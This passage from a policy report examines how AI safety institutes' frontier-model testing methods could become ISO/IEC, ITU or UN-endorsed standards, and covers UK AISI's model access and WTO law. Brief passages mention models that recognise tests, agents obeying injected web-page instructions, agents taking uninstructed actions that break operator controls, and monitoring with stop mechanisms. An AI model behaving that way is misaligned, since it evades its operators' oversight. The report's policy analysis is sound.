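This is very different from Canada's minimum of five things to publish. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified American threshold with the EU AI Act's public criteria for classifying risk. NIST's public drafts and the NSA's classified benchmark come from the same government, but only the drafts could plausibly become the basis of an international standard.

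### What happened to British access

UK AISI's position had looked strong in the spring. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to the original Mythos model for safety testing, and that it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. The institute had £360 million in government funding, while its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million for the year.

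Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to UK AISI. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed this when he wrote to Liam Byrne, the MP who chairs the Commons committee on business and trade. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes him as writing that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

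On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until American authorities had reviewed them. Its two anonymous sources were a senior official and another person familiar with the matter. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and the official said that Washington wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official called this "our policy with every new frontier model".

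A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The confirmation makes the story considerably stronger, but this official was unnamed too. OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not respond.

The request may well explain Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic did not say that anyone had told it to exclude the British. It said in its announcement that it was coordinating with the American government to widen access to domestic and international partners, according to *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, an article on the Greek news site Enikos.

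On 12 October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI was testing "the latest generation of models", including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes him as saying that the government had worked for weeks with Washington and the developers "to retain access". The word "retain" suggests that Britain never lost access, and The Indian Express observed that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss.

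The October announcement leaves a gap, because the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, while the one model Narayan named came from Google. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the Telegraph, write that access was restored after 17 days. That is exactly the time between Politico's story and the Telegraph's on 11 October, so the figure probably reflects the timing of the news coverage more than how long the institute went without any particular model.

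| Claim | Status by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| The United States imposed export controls on two Anthropic models and lifted them on 30 June | Confirmed publicly by Anthropic and the commerce secretary |
| UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 at its release | Confirmed by the institute's director |
| The White House asked two developers to withhold new models from UK AISI | Reported from anonymous sources, with support from an unnamed British official |
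| The request was the reason for the missing Mythos 5.1 | Plausible, but not established |
| UK AISI is testing Gemini 4 Argon and other recent models | Confirmed by the minister, who did not name the others |
| UK AISI has since received Mythos 5.1 | No public confirmation found |

Even on the most cautious reading, the best-funded institute in the Network missed a major model because it was outside the United States. Other members are unlikely to get better treatment. Narayan said that a country relying on another's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access with one another. A guarantee would be more secure than a company's goodwill, though the government that gave it could presumably withdraw it.

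### Five Eyes and the other six members

The day after Narayan's announcement, Britain and Canada renewed their 2024 agreement on AI security. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they promise to work on common standards, hold regular exchanges about methods and risks, and consider swapping staff and coordinating their evaluations. They will also improve how they share information, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting".

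Five Eyes is the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its channels are attractive for sharing secret findings because the five governments already have secure systems, vetted staff and long experience of handling one another's intelligence. The Network does not appear to have any of these on a comparable scale. If UK AISI discovered a model that could hack into power stations, it would make little sense to wait for ten institutes to agree on how to share the finding securely.

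Four of the Network's ten members belong to Five Eyes, but the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea do not. New Zealand belongs to Five Eyes, so it could receive sensitive reports without being a member of the Network.

| | In the Network | Outside the Network |
|---|---|---|
| **In Five Eyes** | Australia, Canada, UK, US | New Zealand |
| **Outside Five Eyes** | EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea | Most other states |

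The agreement doesn't stop Britain or Canada from telling the other six members about a finding, and a government can share intelligence with countries outside the partnership. But those six would depend on someone deciding to tell them. This is especially odd for the EU, whose AI Office has legal duties to supervise advanced models but could learn about a serious danger later than New Zealand.

This is close to Thurnherr's proposal to share general methods with the Network and the most sensitive results with a few trusted allies. In its own paper on disclosure, Canada made the case that sensitive findings could go to all ten members of the Network, but it has now agreed on a narrower route for some of its own reports. These positions may not contradict each other, because the paper is about evaluators in general and the partnership is about two governments.

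The standards work, by contrast, requires openness, because Britain and Canada want interoperable standards that other countries can recognise and adopt. A state outside both groups might therefore receive the full British and Canadian method but none of the findings that worried its creators.

### Can a test become a norm if outsiders can't repeat it?

A sceptical government could argue that scientists trust a measurement because other people can repeat it. On this view, if UK AISI won't release its simulated network and the developer won't release the model, other countries have only Britain's word for the result. They may accept it out of friendship or necessity, but they would be deferring to Britain's authority rather than adopting its method.

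The Network's first joint exercise gives this argument some support. Singapore's score of 89.9% on school maths was too low because of technical faults, which the three institutes found by comparing code and logs. An institute that kept everything secret could miss similar faults for years.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, makes a related complaint about the American framework. It argues that outside tests are meant to give people a reason to trust a model, and that secret tests fail to do this. People may suspect favouritism if the government approves a model, or a political grudge if it blocks one. Cato accepts that the government should hide details that would help an attacker, but objects to hiding the definitions and criteria as well.

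One reply is that institutes can publish a method while keeping the test questions private. Schools publish an exam's syllabus and marking rules but don't show pupils the paper in advance. UK AISI, which has evaluated more than 30 frontier models, already works partly in this way. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* stresses that the institute publishes methods and findings through its Inspect platform. Similarly, anyone can comment on the general method in NIST's November draft on uplift studies without seeing the dangerous tasks in a particular study.

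Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, wants AI rules to have public thresholds and classified tests, similar to American export controls on encryption. De Mooy explains in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that those controls long set public thresholds, such as key length in bits, so companies could work out whether the rules applied to them, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified.

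Public thresholds would make the American system fairer to developers, but they wouldn't give other states a method. Anyone can easily check the length of an encryption key, but it is much harder to check whether an AI model is "able to break into a defended network" without knowing how the government tests for it.

The exam comparison also has a weakness, because two institutes that follow the same public method but write their own tasks may produce tests that differ greatly in difficulty, like the two benchmarks in the Network's cybersecurity exercise. If Kenya's institute built its own simulated network and got a lower score than Britain's, nobody could tell whether the British result was wrong or the Kenyan network was harder to break into.

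Secrecy about elicitation causes a worse problem. Elicitation can change a score by several points on an ordinary reading test, and probably by far more on a dangerous task, but the Forum reserves the details for trusted networks and Thurnherr leaves them to case-by-case decisions. The published method might then omit what most affects the result, and a state that followed it faithfully could conclude that a dangerous model was fairly harmless.

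Outsiders can check a test without repeating it. They don't all need to see the secret files if somebody they trust can inspect them, much as laboratories test samples confidentially under the chemical weapons treaty. A standard could require an institute to publish its general method, let an outside reviewer see the questions, and run a few tasks that it shares with other institutes so that they can compare the difficulty of their tests. This would provide less assurance than full replication, but much more than a government's word alone.

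The other reply is that technology can protect both sides. Bucknall and colleagues describe the difficulty in terms of sets. Let P_D be the information that the developer wants to hide from the evaluator, and P_E what the evaluator wants to hide from the developer. R_D and R_E are what each of them needs from the other. There is a mutual privacy problem when both of these overlaps contain something:

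P_D ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_D ≠ ∅

UK AISI may need a version of a model without safeguards, which the developer would prefer not to share. The developer may want to see what the testers do with it, while the testers want to keep their questions secret. Bucknall and colleagues argue that existing arrangements handle these conflicting needs badly and tend to neglect the evaluator's. They look for solutions in cryptography and specialised hardware.

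A simple cryptographic tool can show that an institute didn't change its questions after seeing the answers. Before the test, the institute runs the file of questions through a program that produces a short code, and publishes the code. Changing a single word in the file would produce a different code. The institute can later show the file to a reviewer, who runs the same program and checks that the codes match. A match doesn't show whether the questions are good.

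Hardware could add protection, because some processors have a sealed area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. A developer could load its model there, the institute could load its questions, and the processor could release only the score. Both sides would have to trust the chip's manufacturer. They would also be unable to read the logs, and the Network's testers found their parsing errors and misnamed files by reading logs. The processor could release the logs to the institute alone, though a third country would still see only the score.

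Safeguards of this kind could make developers more willing to grant access, especially if their main fear is theft. They might not have settled the September dispute, however. According to Politico's source, the White House wanted time to secure American systems before partners received the new models. A sealed processor would have protected the model's weights, but the British would still have learned what the model could do.

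## Turning testing methods into ISO/IEC standards

Governments are unlikely to submit classified tests to a standards committee, because every national delegation can read the drafts. Public rules on how evaluators choose questions, improve prompts and report results are easier to share, and could become an international standard that countries outside the Network could follow.

Developers also have an interest in common testing standards. OpenAI and Anthropic submitted models for British tests, but Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that they repeated their objections to the British and American institutes' lack of common methods.

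An ISO/IEC standard for AI testing methods would most likely come from SC 42, which has worked on AI since 2017. SC 42 is a subcommittee of JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology. The members of ISO and IEC are national standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain. The Network doesn't appear to have sent its July guide to SC 42, though a member country's standards body could propose it at any time.

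### From proposal to publication

For the first time, ISO and IEC have a single set of procedures for all their technical work (ISO/IEC, 2026). According to ISO (2026), the new rules came into force on 5 October and replaced the separate supplement for JTC 1.

A national standards body can propose a new standard. So can the committee's secretariat, another committee or an outside organisation with formal liaison status. ISO has normally expected a liaison organisation to be a legal entity with open membership, so the Network itself would probably not qualify.

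Two-thirds of the voting members have usually had to agree before a project could start. In a committee as large as SC 42, at least five of them also have to name an expert to work on it. Under a separate ISO notice (2026), proposals should now also fit the committee's business plan, but one that departs from it can still go ahead if the proposer explains why.

| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
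| Preliminary (optional) | Experts explore an idea | Up to 24 months |
| Proposal | Members vote on whether to start | 8 or 12 weeks |
| Preparatory | A working group writes a draft | Varies |
| Committee | National bodies comment until they broadly agree | Usually 2 to 4 months per draft |
| Enquiry | All national bodies can vote and comment | Usually about 12 weeks |
| Approval | National bodies vote yes or no on the final text | Usually about 8 weeks |
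| Publication | ISO and IEC put the document on sale | Usually weeks |

Experts from companies, universities and public bodies draft ISO/IEC standards in working groups. An institute that wanted to influence the text of a standard would need staff in the relevant working group, or at least on the national committee that decides how its country votes.

A project must reach approval within 36 months. A full international standard can get one extension of up to 12 months, and ISO automatically cancels projects that miss the deadline. If members approved a project based on the Network's guide in April 2027, it would have until April 2030, or April 2031 with the extension.

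A finished text can sometimes become a standard without much of the usual drafting. The new "adoption process" replaces JTC 1's older fast track and accepts existing documents from committees, liaison organisations and "recognized submitters". SC 42 could perhaps use it for the Network's guide. But the guide is advice and leaves several questions open, so someone would first have to decide which parts should become requirements.

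### How 30 members would vote

SC 42 has participating members, which promise to vote and contribute, and observers. At the enquiry and approval stages, a draft has to meet two conditions, which JSA, the Japanese standards association, sets out in a briefing on the directives:

- At least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour.
- No more than a quarter of all votes are against, including votes from other national bodies.

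Abstentions don't count, and a vote against has normally counted only if it came with technical reasons. The table shows how the rule would work if all 30 participating members of a committee voted.

| Participating members | Other national bodies | Support among participating members | Opposition among all voters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 for, 7 against | No votes | 76.7% | 23.3% | Passes |
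| 22 for, 8 against | No votes | 73.3% | 26.7% | Fails |
| 20 for, 10 against | 10 for | 66.7% | 25% | Passes |
| 19 for, 11 against | 20 for | 63.3% | 22% | Fails |

The monthly update from ISO (2026) simplifies the rule to approval by 75% of the bodies that vote. The simplified rule would wrongly count the last row as approved, where 78% of all voters are in favour but too few participating members are.

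If only the 30 participating members vote, eight of them can block a standard, so the Network's countries could not pass a method that China and seven other members opposed. Voting power is also distributed differently than in the Network, because each country has one vote and the EU has none of its own. Any of its 27 member states that take part vote separately.

A Technical Specification, a less formal document for subjects still developing, has traditionally needed support from only two-thirds of the participating members that vote, so 20 of the 30 would be enough. ISO and IEC can also issue a Publicly Available Specification, which has needed only a simple majority. Both are easier to agree on, but governments may be less willing to base laws on them.

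### Who takes part and what it costs

Roughly 40 countries have been voting members of SC 42 in recent years, including most of the Network's countries, China and India. The American standards body, ANSI, runs the secretariat. Early working group leaders came from Canada, China, Ireland, Japan and the United States, so China has had a role in AI standards through SC 42 that it doesn't have in the Network.

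The main costs of participation are experts' time and travel, which their employers or national bodies usually pay for. Suppose a country sends one expert who earns $60,000 a year, spends one day a week on a project and travels to two meetings a year at $4,000 each. This would cost $20,000 a year, or $60,000 over 36 months. Attending the meetings online would reduce the total to $36,000.

Those sums are small compared with the cost of testing AI agents. A lack of expertise is probably the bigger obstacle, since a country with only two or three people who can evaluate a language model may not want one of them in drafting meetings every week.

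Some African and other lower-income countries have joined SC 42, but membership is a poor measure of their influence, because a country can vote on a finished draft without having sent anyone to the working group that made the main choices. ISO has a policy of twinning standards bodies in developing and developed countries, and it now encourages secretariats to consider chairs from abroad, but neither step would give a country AI evaluators.

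Reading the standards also costs money. ISO's catalogue lists the 34-page main document on testing AI systems at 159 Swiss francs. The document explains how to apply several other standards, which are sold separately. The Network's guide and the main NIST drafts are free.

### The AI testing standards that already exist

ISO and IEC have been publishing documents on AI testing for several years. The 42119 series is the closest to the institutes' work.

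| Document | Subject | Status by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 | Testing AI-based systems | First published in 2020, as guidance without requirements |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Measuring how well machine learning systems classify things | First published in 2022 |
| ISO/IEC TS 25058 | Evaluating the quality of AI systems | Published in 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Published in November 2025 |
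| ISO/IEC TS 42119-3 | Verification and validation, including simulation and formal methods | Final draft; no published edition found |
| ISO/IEC 42119-7 | Red teaming | No published edition found |
| ISO/IEC 42119-8 | Generative systems that respond to prompts | No published edition found |

SC 42 prepared Part 2 with SC 7, the subcommittee for software engineering. Members voted on the final draft between 9 June and 4 August 2025, and ISO published it three months later. Part 3 has taken longer. Serbia's standards institute recorded it as ready for its final vote on 6 February 2026. ANSI's web store sells the draft as "42119-3.2", and the ".2" normally means that members had to consider a second version.

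Under Part 2, testers start with the risks of a particular system and use them to choose the tests. A company with a refund chatbot might decide that paying the wrong person is the most serious risk. It would then plan tests of the data, the model and the payment tool, and keep records that an auditor could read. This is closer to Singapore AISI's method for testing whole systems than to the Network's guide.

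The two approaches could fit together, but they would still leave large gaps in the testing of frontier models. Part 2's published scope doesn't mention elicitation, which the Network's guide covers in detail. It also doesn't mention subjects that the guide leaves out or has no solution for, such as agents that might attack outside computers, human uplift and models that recognise a test. ISO/IEC's Part 7 on red teaming could come out before the Network agrees on a red-teaming method.

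SC 42 could build on existing work to fill these gaps. The Network's guide refers readers to a protocol from METR for agents and to suggestions from the research organisation RAND for uplift studies. But countries outside the Network have not had a vote on either.

Even agreeing on vocabulary would take some work. The Network uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks, while many researchers call that a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the whole exercise. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), American agencies introduced the term "SI control incident" in October for cases where an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that break its operator's rules or controls. If an agent obeys a malicious instruction hidden in a web page, the agencies treat its action as instructed. In the Network's 2025 exercise, obeying such an instruction counted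 as a failure, so two countries could describe the same event differently.

### What the EU already requires of an evaluation

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets broad conditions for a good test. As the Network's guide notes, the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to have three qualities:

- **Internal validity:** the result comes from what the evaluators meant to test and not from a fault in the test. The misnamed file in the Network's cybersecurity exercise damaged internal validity.
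- **External validity:** the result also holds outside the test.
- **Reproducibility:** another team with the same materials and method can get a similar result.

These conditions describe a good result but do not give a full method for reaching it. An ISO/IEC standard could supply more of the method, such as how many answers people must check when a language model marks them. The code is voluntary, but the AI Act lets providers of the most advanced models rely on it to show that they are meeting their legal duties until a European harmonised standard is available.

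### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

A standard becomes binding only when a government or a customer requires it. A law can name the standard directly, or it can give an advantage to companies that follow it, as EU law does with European harmonised standards. A company that complies with a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal duties the standard covers, and a regulator that disagrees has to show why. An ISO/IEC standard has this effect only after the European standards bodies adopt it and the European Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal.

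If a law names the 2030 edition of a standard, companies must keep using that edition after the standard changes, until legislators amend the law. If the law names the standard without a date, new editions can apply automatically, but the country then gives some control over its rules to a committee in which it has at most one vote.

Government purchasing may be quicker. A health ministry could refuse to buy a chatbot unless the supplier provided a test report that followed the standard. Parties to the WTO's procurement agreement are supposed to base technical specifications on international standards where these exist. Only a minority of WTO members have joined the agreement, but it covers services as well as goods, which is useful for AI.

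A treaty could also make a method binding. Scholefield and colleagues propose one that would require audits of models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, with a network of safety institutes in charge. Countries that joined would have to accept the audits, whether or not ISO had adopted the method. Such a treaty would presumably be much harder to achieve than a technical standard.

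### What the WTO's rule on standards requires

The WTO Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade is meant to stop countries from using technical rules to keep out foreign products. Under Article 2.4, a country that makes a mandatory technical rule for products must base it on the relevant international standard if one exists or is nearly complete. It can depart from the standard if the standard would be "ineffective or inappropriate" for a legitimate aim, such as safety or national security.

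Suppose a country requires care robots to refuse instructions that would injure a patient. If ISO/IEC had a standard on how robots should behave, the country would have to base its requirement on that standard. Article 5.4, which covers testing and inspection, sets a similar rule for the method of checking a robot. The country could still add a test for its own language if the international method missed dangerous answers in that language.

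Following an international standard also brings some legal protection. If a rule has a legitimate aim and follows the standard, the WTO presumes that it isn't an unnecessary barrier to trade, though another country can try to prove otherwise. If a rule departs from the standard, a country that complains has to prove that the standard would have been effective and appropriate, as the WTO's Appellate Body decided in a 2002 dispute over the labelling of sardines.

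Both articles affect only countries that have chosen to make rules, and neither forces a country to regulate or test AI. Trade law could therefore make national tests more alike without getting every country to test.

### Why the Network's guide probably doesn't count

The WTO agreement defines an international body as one whose membership is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. ISO/IEC list openness among the WTO's six principles for international standards, along with transparency, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to development.

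A fixed group of governments founded the Network, which has published no general right to join. Its members want governments elsewhere to use the guide, but using it does not give those governments a place in the body that writes it.

A dispute about tuna suggests how the WTO might treat the Network's testing methods. Mexico argued that the United States should have based its "dolphin-safe" label on a definition from an international dolphin conservation agreement. In 2012, the Appellate Body ruled that the definition was not an international standard, because new countries could join the agreement only by invitation. Mexico said the invitation was a formality, but didn't persuade the judges. The Network would have an even weaker case unless it created a way for any country to join.

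A government could still copy the Network's guide into its own law, but it couldn't claim the legal protection that comes with following an international standard, and other WTO members wouldn't have to base their own rules on the same text. If SC 42 adopted the guide, it would matter much less that a closed group wrote it, because countries outside the Network would have had a chance to change it and vote on it.

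### Are AI models goods?

The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade covers products but not services. A care robot is clearly a product, even if a language model controls it. A chatbot that runs on a company's servers and answers over the internet looks much more like a service. A model that customers download falls somewhere in between, and WTO members have argued since the 1990s about how to classify things that companies deliver electronically.

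This limits Article 2.4 where the institutes most need it, because many frontier models reach customers online. The WTO's agreement on services has a weaker rule. When the WTO judges whether certain national requirements comply, it must take account of the international standards a country applies, but the country doesn't have to base its rules on them. That agreement also uses the open-membership test, so the Network's guide would probably fail there too.

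Security exceptions further reduce the effect of trade law. The agreement on technical barriers recognises national security as a legitimate aim and lets a country withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. The United States would therefore have strong grounds for keeping its classified cyber benchmark secret.

The WTO's main agreement on goods also lets countries take some actions they consider necessary for their essential security, but lawyers disagree about whether this exception covers technical rules. In a 2019 case between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel decided that it could review whether the conditions for using the exception were met. The United States maintains that each country decides this for itself. A country that loses a case can also appeal to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019.

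An ISO/IEC standard would therefore have the most legal effect on ordinary safety tests of physical products and the least on tests for cyberattacks and weapons, which are the main reason several governments set up institutes.

### Can a standard keep up with AI?

The strongest practical objection is that a standard takes years to develop, while a test can become obsolete in months. According to a summary in the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete alone has been doubling every few months. Over a 36-month project, that length would grow 512-fold if it doubled every four months and 64-fold if it doubled every six. Tasks that were hard when the project began would probably be useless for testing by the time members approved the standard.

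Test settings can become just as outdated. In the Network's July 2025 exercise, doubling an agent's limit of 2.5 million tokens barely improved its results, so a committee might reasonably have made 2.5 million the standard. But UK AISI has since reported that raising such limits changes how capable a model appears and how fast frontier models seem to be improving. A country that kept to the standard limit would underestimate newer models.

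Governments can work faster outside ISO. The Network took five months to turn its February 2026 statement into the July guide. Ten members with similar aims can agree more quickly than 40 countries that include the United States and China, although the result has less standing with those outside the Network.

However, much of a good testing procedure changes slowly. In 2030, evaluators will still need to keep their tuning questions separate from their final questions, and the formula for a margin of error is much older than language models. Full logs and a clear record of the model version should also remain useful. The pace of change is therefore a good argument against standardising particular questions, but a much weaker one against standardising how evaluators use them.

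### Fixing the procedure and leaving the questions open

Policymakers face a similar problem with the computing thresholds that decide which models a law covers. Scholefield and colleagues cite a proposal to revise these thresholds as often as every couple of months, and note that the EU AI Act delegates such revisions to a specialist office. A testing standard could likewise set the rule and let a faster body update the details.

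| Part of the test | What the standard could fix | What experts could revise |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | How to choose them and keep the final set unseen | The questions and benchmarks |
| Agent's token limit | Raise it until extra tokens make little difference, and report the results | The highest limit that evaluators must try |
| LLM judge | People re-mark a random sample, and the report gives the error rate | Which judges are suitable |
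| Safety of the test | Isolation, live monitoring and a way to stop the agent | The software and network settings |
| Report | Purpose, model version, settings, uncertainty and conflicts of interest | Templates and examples |

The rule for token limits would remain useful as models changed, but a small institute might be unable to afford it. Raising the limit in the earlier $25,000 agentic test from 5 million tokens per attempt to 20 million could increase the cost to $100,000. If the agent wasn't told its limit, evaluators wouldn't need separate runs for the lower limits, because the logs would record how many tokens each successful attempt took.

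ISO and IEC can already update the contents of a standard without rewriting its main text, because their directives provide for maintenance agencies and for standards in the form of databases. The three-letter currency codes work this way. The standard sets the system, and an agency adds or removes codes when countries change their currencies. An agency for AI tests could retire a saturated benchmark and add a harder one within weeks.

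But choosing a benchmark is much more contentious than recording a new currency. Developers might press for tests that suit their models, and governments might distrust an agency in a rival country. The agency would also need to keep some test questions private. Beginning with reports might be easier, since ISED, the Canadian ministry, has already listed the information that evaluators should always publish.

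A standard for reports would at least expose weak tests. A developer could follow every procedure and still choose easy questions, but it would have to explain the choice and show how people or other models had scored. Preregistration would also help, by making it harder to change the method after seeing a bad result. In the version the Network's guide describes, evaluators settle on their experiments and a draft report before they start work on the model.

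The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) seems to favour developing practices before turning them into formal standards. On 22 September, the British prime minister told the United Nations that the UK would work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency. Three weeks later, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out a plan to work with developers and others on best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards". It says the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers.

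The plan covers how companies manage risks while they develop and oversee AI, so it is broader than the Network's work on test methods. UK AISI argues that rapid progress has outpaced several existing practices and that some risks now appear before a model is released. Trying new controls inside companies first could prevent a committee from standardising ones that don't work.

This order also gives the companies and the leading institutes a head start. Other countries would get a formal vote only if the practices reached a body such as SC 42. By then, developers might have built their software and contracts around those practices. In a committee of 30 voting members, an objecting country would need seven allies to block the text.

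## What the ITU and other UN bodies could add

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN agency that writes technical standards, mainly for telephone, radio and data networks. Almost every government belongs to it, including the 158 outside the Network. The ITU could adopt a testing method as a standard. The UN General Assembly could endorse a method and encourage governments to use it, but it could not adopt a standard detailed enough to be useful.

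### How the ITU adopts a recommendation

The ITU has 194 member states, and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations also take part, according to Business News This Week's *ITU Member States re-elect Doreen Bogdan-Martin as Secretary-General* (2026). Companies can help to draft its standards, but only governments vote. ISO/IEC's members are national standards bodies, some of them private, such as ANSI in the United States. In the ITU, a communications ministry or regulator usually represents each country, so an AI safety institute would have to persuade that ministry or regulator to take up its method.

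The ITU calls its standards recommendations. Experts draft them in study groups, and a finished draft then goes through one of two procedures.

ITU members have four weeks to comment on a technical draft. If nobody raises a serious problem, the ITU can approve the draft within about two months. If a dispute continues, the draft goes to a meeting of the study group. The group has normally been able to approve a draft if no more than one government present objects.

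If a draft affects policy or regulation, the ITU consults all its member states for about three months. The study group may consider the draft for approval only if at least 70% of the states that reply agree. The draft is then approved only if no government present at the meeting opposes it.

If 60 governments reply to the consultation, 42 must agree for the draft to go forward. One government could then still block it at the meeting, even if the other 59 supported it. In the 30-member ISO/IEC committee described in the previous section, blocking a text took eight opponents.

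The choice of procedure would therefore matter a lot. A recommendation on how to calculate a margin of error would probably count as technical. One on testing whether a model can attack a power grid would be much more likely to count as policy, especially if the draft specified what score should worry governments.

Like ISO/IEC standards, ITU recommendations are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The ITU also administers some binding treaties, such as the Radio Regulations, but a country could ignore a recommendation on AI testing without breaching any of them. Because any UN member can join the ITU, its recommendations would be much more likely than the Network's guide to count as international standards in a trade dispute.

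### The ITU's work on AI testing

The ITU held a seminar on AI benchmarking on 10 July 2026, during its AI for Good summit. RCC's *Benchmarks and AI Testing* (2026), from an organisation of communications authorities in former Soviet countries, lists three themes:

- benchmarking and monitoring AI systems to catch a decline in their performance
- using AI in the testing process, from working out the requirements to writing the report
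- using AI to generate test scripts automatically

Only the benchmarking and monitoring work is clearly about testing AI. The other two themes seem to be mostly about using AI to test other things. A phone company might use a model to predict faults in its network, for example, and the model could become less accurate after the company changes its equipment. Monitoring would show when to retrain it. This work is useful for product quality, but it has little to do with whether a model could help somebody make a weapon or break into a bank.

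The speakers also described a Central Asian "sandbox" for AI benchmarking, which RCC is setting up with two Russian universities. No Central Asian country belongs to the Network, so a shared place to compare AI systems could meet a need there. The sandbox would not give those countries access to unreleased models.

The ITU has done more ambitious testing work in medicine. From 2018 to 2023, it ran a group with the World Health Organization (WHO) that developed ways to benchmark medical AI, including on data that developers had not seen. The WHO supplied medical knowledge that a telecommunications agency lacks. The ITU would need similar partners to test for dangerous capabilities. The WHO could help with biology and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) with nuclear risks, but no UN agency has comparable experience of breaking into computer networks.

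### What the November 2026 conference decided

The ITU's member states set its priorities every four years at a Plenipotentiary Conference. The latest, in Doha, ended on 27 November 2026, and 179 member states took part. IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026) lists three AI priorities for the ITU: promoting the secure and interoperable use of AI, supporting international AI standards and best practices "for more efficient, resilient" communications technologies, and helping developing countries to build skills.

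This gives the ITU a reason to continue its current work on benchmarks, but it is a weak basis for testing frontier models because it links AI standards to the performance of communications technology. The published priorities include nothing on weapons, loss of control or testing before release. A study group could perhaps argue that AI-driven cyberattacks threaten the resilience of networks, but that would be a strained reading of the text.

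The Network's governments are well placed to ask the ITU for more. *ITU elects members of ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board* (Business News This Week, 2026) lists eight of the Network's ten members among the winners of seats on the 48-seat Council, which will run the ITU between conferences from 2027 to 2030. The other two are Singapore and the EU, which is not a state. China also won a seat. The Network's members don't appear to have proposed their guide to the ITU so far.

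### The Seoul Statement of December 2025

The ITU, ISO and IEC issued a joint Seoul Statement on 2 December 2025, at the International AI Standards Summit. It is easy to confuse with the Seoul Statement of Intent of May 2024, which led to the Network. ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026) reproduces the 2025 text, in which the three organisations make four commitments:

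- to take account of AI's effects on people and society when they develop standards
- to improve their understanding of how standards and human rights affect each other
- to strengthen a broad community of people who write and use AI standards
- to work with governments and companies on training and other capacity building

None of these is a commitment to write a test. The statement comes closest where it says that "conformity assessment" (checking whether a product or organisation meets a standard) helps standards to build trust. It gives no deadlines and mentions no dangerous capabilities.

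An institute that proposed tests in more languages could still cite the statement's commitment on social effects, since the Network's own exercises showed that safeguards work differently across languages. If the statement leads the three organisations to cooperate more closely, they might also avoid writing competing standards. They and their partners already share a database of more than 700 AI standards and technical reports, according to Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel*.

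Global Network Initiative's *GNI at the Seoul AI Standards Summit* (2025) calls the statement "an important first step" and says the next task is to turn it into concrete standards. This seems fair. GNI's main interest is human rights, but testing also needs the statement to be turned into concrete standards.

### What the General Assembly has already endorsed

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, proposed by the United States, in March 2024. It encouraged countries to identify, evaluate and test for risks before deploying AI systems, using measures that work across borders. A second resolution, proposed by China, followed in July and focused on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity.

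In September 2024, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a broader agreement on technology. It called on standards organisations to promote interoperable AI standards that uphold safety, reliability, sustainability and human rights. The three texts already support testing and common standards in principle, but they don't specify how to test a model or which dangers to test for.

The Compact had some effect. Less than a month later, ISO, IEC and the ITU announced the Seoul summit, which a notice republished by Contract Laboratory (2024) describes as a direct response to a UN call to action. But the summit, held more than a year later, produced no testing method. Its main outcome was the four general commitments of the Seoul Statement.

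### What another endorsement could achieve

A new resolution could be more specific. It could ask ISO/IEC and the ITU to develop a standard on evaluating frontier models, invite governments to use the standard when they buy AI products, and ask the UN Secretary-General to report on which countries can run the tests. It might also help officials in small countries get money for testing from their finance ministries or foreign donors.

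In 2025 the General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which published a brief on loss of control in September 2026. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the Secretary-General, encouraged AI safety institutes to engage with the panel. If they did, the panel could explain to all governments what a test result means and how much confidence to have in it. This would help countries that see only the results.

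But General Assembly resolutions on subjects like this are recommendations. They can't oblige OpenAI to let a Brazilian institute examine a model, or Brazil to accept a British test result. Diplomats are also unlikely to settle details such as how many attempts an agent should get at a task, and these would soon need revising anyway.

The Security Council is the only UN body that can impose legal duties on every country without each country's consent. In 2004 it required all states to have laws to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups. It could in theory also require laws on AI testing, but any of its five permanent members could veto the decision.

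| Route | Could one opposed government stop it? | Would it bind countries? |
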